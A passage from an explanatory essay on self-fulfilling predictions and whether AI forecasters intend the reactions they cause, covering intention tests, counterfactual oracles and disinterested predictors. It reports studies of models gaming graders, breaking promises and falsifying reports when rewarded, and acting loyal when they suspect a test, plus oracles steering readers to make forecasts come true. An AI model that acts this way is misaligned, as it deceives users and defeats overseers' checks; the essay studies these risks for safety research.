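| 94.6% | 0.862 | 0.898 |

When depositors react, announcing 94.6% lowers the chance of a run to 92.6%, and she scores less than she would by exaggerating. If the high chance of a run is guaranteed whatever she announces, she scores slightly more by being honest. The guarantee makes honesty at least as good as exaggerating, so by Ward and colleagues' definition she intends the high chance of a run. This agrees with the earlier analysis, where she exaggerated only because of the effect on depositors.

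But suppose she will announce only honest forecasts and picks 90% over 60% because its expected score is higher, 0.82 rather than 0.52. If the chance of a run were 90% whatever she announced, announcing 60% would score 0.64, and 90% would still be the best answer. The simple test therefore detects no intention, even though she rejected 60% because of the state it would leave the depositors in.

This happens at every fixed point, because fixed points are stable. Holding the outcome fixed can reveal that a forecaster has departed from a stable answer, but not that she has chosen one stable answer over another for its score. That choice is revealed by treating the copy of her answer that goes to the scorer separately from the copy that goes to depositors. If 90% were already in the scorer's file and the chance of a run were already 90%, telling depositors 60% would be just as good for her score.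 Both guarantees are needed for this to be true.

The two copies are hard to use in an experiment, though, because the experimenter would need to show the scorer one answer and the depositors another without changing how the forecaster understands her task. There are two simpler ways to find out more.

### Taking away the audience

One test is to stop the answer from having any effect and see whether it changes. The experimenter might promise to keep the forecast sealed until the week it covers is over. If the forecaster still gives the same answer, that is good evidence that she didn't choose it for its effects. A different answer may only mean that she had taken her readers' reactions into account.

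Suppose that the chance of a run is 56% if nobody hears the forecast, and that a public forecast adds a fifth of the probability it announces. The only honest public forecast is then 70%, because announcing it adds 14 percentage points to the original 56%. A forecaster who insists on honesty will write 56% in a sealed envelope and 70% in the newspaper. She has allowed for her readers' reactions but hasn't tried to produce any particular reaction. A forecaster who wants the best quadratic score will also write 56% in the envelope, but will print about 76.7%, making the real chance about 71.3%.

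Both forecasters change their answers when they lose their audience, so that test can't distinguish them. Holding the outcome fixed can, because only one of them then changes answer. If the chance is 70% whatever they report, the honest forecaster still reports 70%. If it is 71.3% whatever they report, the other forecaster goes from reporting 76.7% to reporting 71.3%.

Even then, a change of answer doesn't always show intention. Suppose a third forecaster doesn't know that anyone reads her column and prints 56%. Her readers react by raising the chance of a run to 67.2%. If the experimenter tells her that the chance is 67.2%, she will change her answer too, although she never meant to influence anybody. But 67.2% would have been a better answer for her even with readers reacting to it, whereas the forecaster who exaggerated did better by exaggerating. An experimenter should therefore check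 whether the original answer did better than the new one when it could affect the outcome.

### Changing which answer pays

The other way is to change how well the self-fulfilling answers score and see whether the forecaster's choice follows. In the bank example, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally. Suppose depositors become calmer when they hear good news, so the lower honest forecast is now 5%, while 60% and 90% stay the same. A forecast of 5% scores 0.905, and a forecast of 90% still scores 0.82. A forecaster who picks the honest answer with the highest score will now choose 5%. If the experimenter instead makes panics easier to predict, the forecaster will choose the forecast that makes a panic likely.

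| How the forecaster reached her answer | Chance of a run held fixed | Audience removed | Calm made easier to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She kept announcing the chance that her last forecast had produced, and settled at 90% | Stays at 90% | Changes | Stays at 90% |
| She chose 90% from the honest forecasts for its score | Stays at 90% | Changes | Moves to 5% |
| She announced 100% for its score | Falls to 94.6% | Changes | Moves close to 0% |

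Only the last column distinguishes a forecaster who happened to settle at 90% from one who chose 90% because it would score well. The table assumes that the bank is safe if nobody hears the forecast, and that all three forecasters know how depositors behave or can learn it from results.

An organiser who can't change the depositors could change the prizes, for example by adding a tenth of a point whenever there is no run. This doesn't alter which report is best for any given chance of a run, so the scoring rule is still proper. But the honest forecast of 10% is now worth 0.91, and the honest forecast of 90% only 0.83. A forecaster who switches to 10% is choosing an outcome for the points it brings. But the bonus gives her a stake in avoiding a run, much as the speculator's bet gave her a stake in failure. Her switch would show that she will steer depositors for points, but not that she would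 do so for accuracy alone.

The choice won't follow the scores if the forecaster predicts survival out of kindness, or if there is only one self-fulfilling answer.

### Trying it on real systems

Running such tests on an AI system requires inferring its intentions from its behaviour, because nobody can look up its diagram of the world. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of their definition, in which a system intends an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that makes the best choice in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, conditions that real systems meet only roughly.

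They apply the test to a game-playing agent that had learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where there was always a coin. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that it gave its first answer in order to get the user to call for help.

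Another result shows how such a test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the extra sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A forecasting system might react similarly if told that a lottery would decide whether there was a run.

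Single examples are weak evidence for this reason. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a method for judging, after the event, whether an autonomous agent acted intentionally. The method combines an "intention quotient" with a measure of the agent's influence. If the agent's actions don't provide enough evidence, the method generates similar scenarios until the evidence is sufficient or it reaches a set limit. For a forecasting system, one might vary the bank's cash, the number of readers and how nervous they are, and check whether the system exaggerates more when it has more influence. A system that is merely overconfident would exaggerate just as much when it had no influence.

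The closest experiment to changing which answer is rewarded is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether language models do what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded completing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

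The models tested were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents implied that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time if they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more than the earlier version's on what the documents implied the grader rewarded.

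This doesn't show that o3 would start a bank run to make a forecast accurate, because the model could break the promise by itself, whereas a forecaster has to rely on other people. But the method could be adapted by having one copy of a forecasting model learn from invented reports that calm depositors are easier to predict, and another from reports that panicking depositors are. Both a calm and a panicky forecast would still need to be able to fulfil themselves. If each copy then chose the outcome it had learned was more predictable, that would be strong evidence that it selected its answers for the reactions they produce. Reports implying only that the grader rewards high probabilities would not be enough, because a model could act on that without considering depositors at all.

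Højmark and colleagues trained these beliefs into the models, partly because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a test. They found cases where this happened, including one in which a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it, so it looked loyal to users while still trying to please the grader. A forecasting system that recognised the equivalent test could likewise pick the less predictable outcome while someone was checking, then go back to the more predictable one.

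## Removing the influence from the choice of answer

A forecasting system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Several researchers have therefore tried to build predictors that gain nothing from people's reactions to their forecasts. If this works, depositors who read that a bank will fail may still cause its failure by withdrawing their money, but the predictor will not have used the withdrawals as a means of making its forecast accurate.

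Most of this work concerns oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out that an oracle can still affect the world because people act on its answers. Its designers could train it to pick whichever self-fulfilling answer is best for humanity. But then they would have to give it good values, a task they had hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

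Hudson and Treutlein prefer an oracle that ignores the effects of its answer when choosing it. They call such an oracle *consequence-blind*, and one that takes the effects into account *consequence-aware*. A consequence-blind oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, and on that assumption only one answer is right. In scoring-rule terms, it responds to the matching part of the score and ignores the steering part.

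Hudson and Treutlein describe an oracle that has an accurate picture of everything, including the computer it runs on, but doesn't identify that computer as itself. It is like a lorry driver who hears on the radio that a lorry has shed its load and expects a traffic jam, without realising that the lorry is hers.

Such an oracle might still arrive at a self-fulfilling answer. To predict what depositors will do, it has to predict what the newspaper's oracle will tell them, which means modelling an oracle that is modelling an oracle, and so on. Hudson and Treutlein suggest avoiding this regress by having the oracle assume that the published answer comes from something much simpler, such as a fixed set of probabilities.

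### Learning only from answers that nobody reads

The best-known design comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assumed the worst about the oracle, namely that it is arbitrarily intelligent and would talk its way out of confinement if that paid. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. Someone asks about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives an answer.
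2. A random process occasionally hides the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

The oracle's reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer is erased unread and 0 otherwise. The oracle therefore does best by announcing the expected value of F *given that nobody reads the answer*. It can't raise its score by frightening people, because it earns points only when nobody sees its answer.

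Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies make profits of 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the network publishes a forecast of 6, the company makes 7.8. Training reduced the network's error on hidden forecasts to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong.

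For this company, only a forecast of 10.5 would be right once published, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A system that kept learning from the results of its published forecasts would approach that number. The counterfactual oracle keeps forecasting 6 because it never learns from a result that its readers influenced.

Everitt and colleagues represent the design with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy without readers, so no path runs from people's reactions to the reward. The oracle therefore can't intend those reactions, by Ward and colleagues' result about paths.

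The price is that the answer describes a world its readers aren't in. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer already knows that its assumption is false. How much this matters depends on the question. If a bank is sound and depositors stay calm when they hear nothing, the oracle will say that the bank will survive, and this will still be right after they read it. If someone asks about future dangers, the mismatch can even be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about risks want answers that they can then make false. (In that paper's variant of the design, erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so people don't have to give up any real answers.)

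Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers, which people always read. They warn against asking it any question whose answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, because the oracle would then be "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". The yes-or-no question about the bank is of this kind.

### How readers get back in

Hiding an answer works only if nobody finds out what the oracle would have told them. Suppose the random process hides the answer about the company that would make 6, and the investors ask a second oracle instead. It publishes 6, the company makes 7.8, and the automatic system scores the first oracle's hidden answer against 7.8. If investors do this every time an answer is hidden, the answers will rise to 8.9, then 9.5, and eventually 10.5, just as they would if none were hidden.

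Armstrong and O'Rourke told users not to ask again. Hudson and Treutlein think that users will ask again in practice, perhaps in different words. They add that answers to different questions can be logically connected, so a published answer to one question can reveal a hidden answer to another.

Users who never ask twice can still get self-fulfilling predictions if other people have oracles too. In Hudson and Treutlein's example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people did read the other's. With the numbers from the company example, and readers who go by the average of whatever forecasts they see, each oracle should answer 4.2 plus 60% of the other's forecast, so they agree only at 10.5. In the bank case, they could agree on either failure or survival and be right.

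Each oracle treats the other's answer as part of the world, like the astronomer's comet, and neither uses the reaction to its own answer. Together they still reach the self-fulfilling answer that the design was supposed to avoid.

Another approach is to have the oracle predict what would happen if it didn't exist. But people would still want an answer, and would probably build another oracle. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that only a world where nobody can build oracles avoids the problem completely. Such a world may be too unlike the real one to be informative, and they don't know how to train an oracle to predict it, since nobody can observe what happens there.

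### What past data leave open

Hiding answers is slow and expensive, so a developer might prefer to train an oracle on historical records, which its answers can't have affected. Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained this way to keep acting as if its answers had no effect. Hudson and Treutlein are less confident. The records contain no case in which an answer changed an outcome, so many different policies fit them equally well.

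The table shows the outcomes of some of these policies in the earlier bank example, where the honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. It assumes the bank would be safe if nobody heard a forecast.

| What the oracle learned to do | What it does when depositors will read the answer |
|---|---|
| Predict what would happen if its answer stayed hidden | Announces almost no chance of a run |
| Report a probability that will be correct once published | Announces 10%, 60% or 90%, without caring which |
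| Get the best expected score for this answer | Announces 100% |
| Get the best total score over all its answers | May accept a worse score now to get easier questions later |
| Make its earlier answers turn out right | If asked again in midweek, gives whatever answer makes the first one come true |

The last of these policies would lead an oracle to write the columnist's frightening follow-up. It would also have looked perfectly innocent throughout training.

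Hudson and Treutlein think training may favour an oracle that honestly reports its probability estimates. Any oracle has to make these estimates, and working out which report will score best is an extra step that gains nothing during training. But this is an argument about which policy is simpler, and they admit that nobody knows how to make training produce a consequence-blind oracle.

The same uncertainty appeared in early discussions of language models. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) listed about ten things that a model trained to predict text might be. They included a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy and an agent that deceives people to gain power. They hoped for the predictive model and assumed it would be *myopic*, meaning that it would choose each output because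 it was the best prediction, never to make later predictions easier. They thought prediction was simple enough to be the easiest goal to instil. But they also wrote that people can't safely do anything with a model if all they know about it is that it was trained on prediction.

Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that a grader scores highly. Højmark and colleagues, whose experiment with broken promises came up earlier, provide the best evidence on whether this training makes a model pursue the score itself. As with oracles, this is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because a model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

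They separated the two with the same kind of invented documents, which now described conflicting preferences between the grader and other authorities on matters with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average over 14 kinds of coding task, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier versions did. The difference between versions was much smaller when the conflict didn't involve the grader, such as when it was between users and OpenAI's leadership.

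The trend was clear on some tasks but weak or mixed on others, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. It also appeared in a second test of honesty, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. They also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, after other researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in its tests. On one point of coding style, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training increased the shift from 2 points to only 15.

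So describing a trained system as pursuing its score is no longer far-fetched, though none of these tests involved readers' reactions. The results apply most directly to a forecaster that developers train by publishing its answers and rewarding the accurate ones, and much less to a system that has only ever learned to match old records. Højmark and colleagues' measure also doesn't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. In the second case, accuracy would itself be a means to that goal, and a run that made the answer accurate would be a means to accuracy.

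### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the proposal, concedes that several predictions may each be correct if the system makes them. Even a purely predictive AI could then, in effect, choose among self-fulfilling prophecies.

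Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this by assigning prediction to a separate component, the Predictor, which learns only from a fixed set of records. Its developers may not reward it for anything that happens after people see its answers. They also may not choose between two versions of it by checking which one's published forecasts came true, since that would favour a version that had found a way to steer events towards its forecasts.

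The Predictor can still estimate the consequences of a prediction, such as the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes 90%. It treats the published figure as set from outside. Bengio and colleagues call it *disinterested*, meaning that training gives it no preference about which outcome follows.

A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a stable answer, meaning a figure that the Predictor would still give after taking its publication into account. If there are several, it chooses between them by criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. It can also withhold the answer if publishing seems too dangerous. In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% would all be stable, and the Scaffold would presumably publish 10%.

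Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. This probability is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses before training, multiplied by a factor measuring how much training can increase that share. They argue, but don't prove, that both factors should be small. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training met their requirements.

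More importantly for self-fulfilling predictions, the argument covers only harms that need many coordinated errors, or very large ones. A single, entirely correct forecast can cause a bank to fail. A perfectly honest Predictor could still supply that forecast, so the Scaffold has to prevent the harm. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs checks on the whole system.

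Heitzig wants to remove the choice from this last step because he worries that picking one self-fulfilling answer over another "is an act". He doesn't object to the influence itself, since people consult oracles to act on what they learn. He would have the oracle report a range instead of a single answer, using a mathematical rule fixed in advance. Under some conditions on how readers react, one end of the range is the chance of the event if the oracle gives no answer. The other end is the stable answer reached by starting from that chance and updating repeatedly.

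Applied to the bank example, with readers who react to a range no more strongly than to some single figure within it, the rule gives these reports:

- If the chance of a run is 30% without an answer, the oracle reports 10% to 30%.
- If it is 70% without an answer, the oracle reports 70% to 90%.

The oracle has no choice left to make, though the second report might well start a run. The designers still have to choose a rule, because Heitzig also offers a more even-handed one that includes every honest forecast. Under that rule, the oracle would report 10% to 90% in both cases, a range too wide to be of much use.

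### Neither intended nor foreseen

These designs change the answer to the question about means in different ways. A counterfactual oracle may know that people will read most of its answers and how they will react. It gains nothing from their reactions, so if it starts a bank run, the run is a foreseen side effect. Heitzig's oracle is similar, since it must predict how readers would react to each possible report. It is like the regulator who must publish whatever a formula produces.

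A truly consequence-blind oracle neither intends a run as a means nor foresees it as an effect of its answer, because it doesn't connect the two. It may not expect a run at all, or it may expect one the way the lorry driver expects the traffic jam. The doctrine of double effect compares two ways an agent can knowingly cause harm, so it doesn't apply to this oracle, which doesn't knowingly cause anything.

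A human forecaster who arranged never to find out how her columns affected banks could hardly excuse herself by saying that she hadn't foreseen the effect. In the oracle's case, the designers arranged the ignorance, and they know what they kept from it.

So the question of means or side effect applies, at least in part, to the people who design the oracle and publish its answers. Suppose an editor has a forecast from a consequence-blind oracle that a bank will fail, and she knows that printing it will start a run. If she prints it because depositors ought to know, the run is a side effect, though she still needs a serious enough reason and should look for a less harmful way to tell them. But if she prints the same forecast from the same oracle because the run will improve her newspaper's record for accuracy, she is using the depositors just as the original forecaster did.

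The people who write a Scaffold's criteria also have intentions about depositors. If they tell it to publish 10% rather than 90% because fewer people will get hurt, they are using the depositors' calm as a means of preventing harm. That seems a good thing to intend. The design also requires somebody to write down the choice of outcome, which nobody could otherwise inspect, so anyone can read the criteria and object to them.

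An operator who doesn't know what effect an answer will have neither intends nor foresees that effect, which is one reason to want people who deploy predictive tools to be able to explain the tools' effects. Operators also can't assume that a simple system will have little influence. Naito and Shirado found comparable effects whether they presented the predictor as a virtual agent, as a chat assistant or with only the label "AI". They suggest that people respond more to how much authority a predictor seems to have than to how sophisticated it is.

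Depositors usually withdraw their money to keep it safe, not to make the forecast accurate, and each would be glad if nobody else withdrew. So if the oracle is blind and the editor only wants to inform people, thousands of people can make a forecast come true without anyone acting for that purpose.

A disinterested predictor could also make it easier for people to steer events deliberately. A speculator who had bet against a bank could ask it what would happen if a newspaper published each of twenty forecasts, and then get the most damaging one into print. The better the predictor is at estimating these effects, the more useful it is to her. Bengio and colleagues exclude this kind of misuse from their safety argument.
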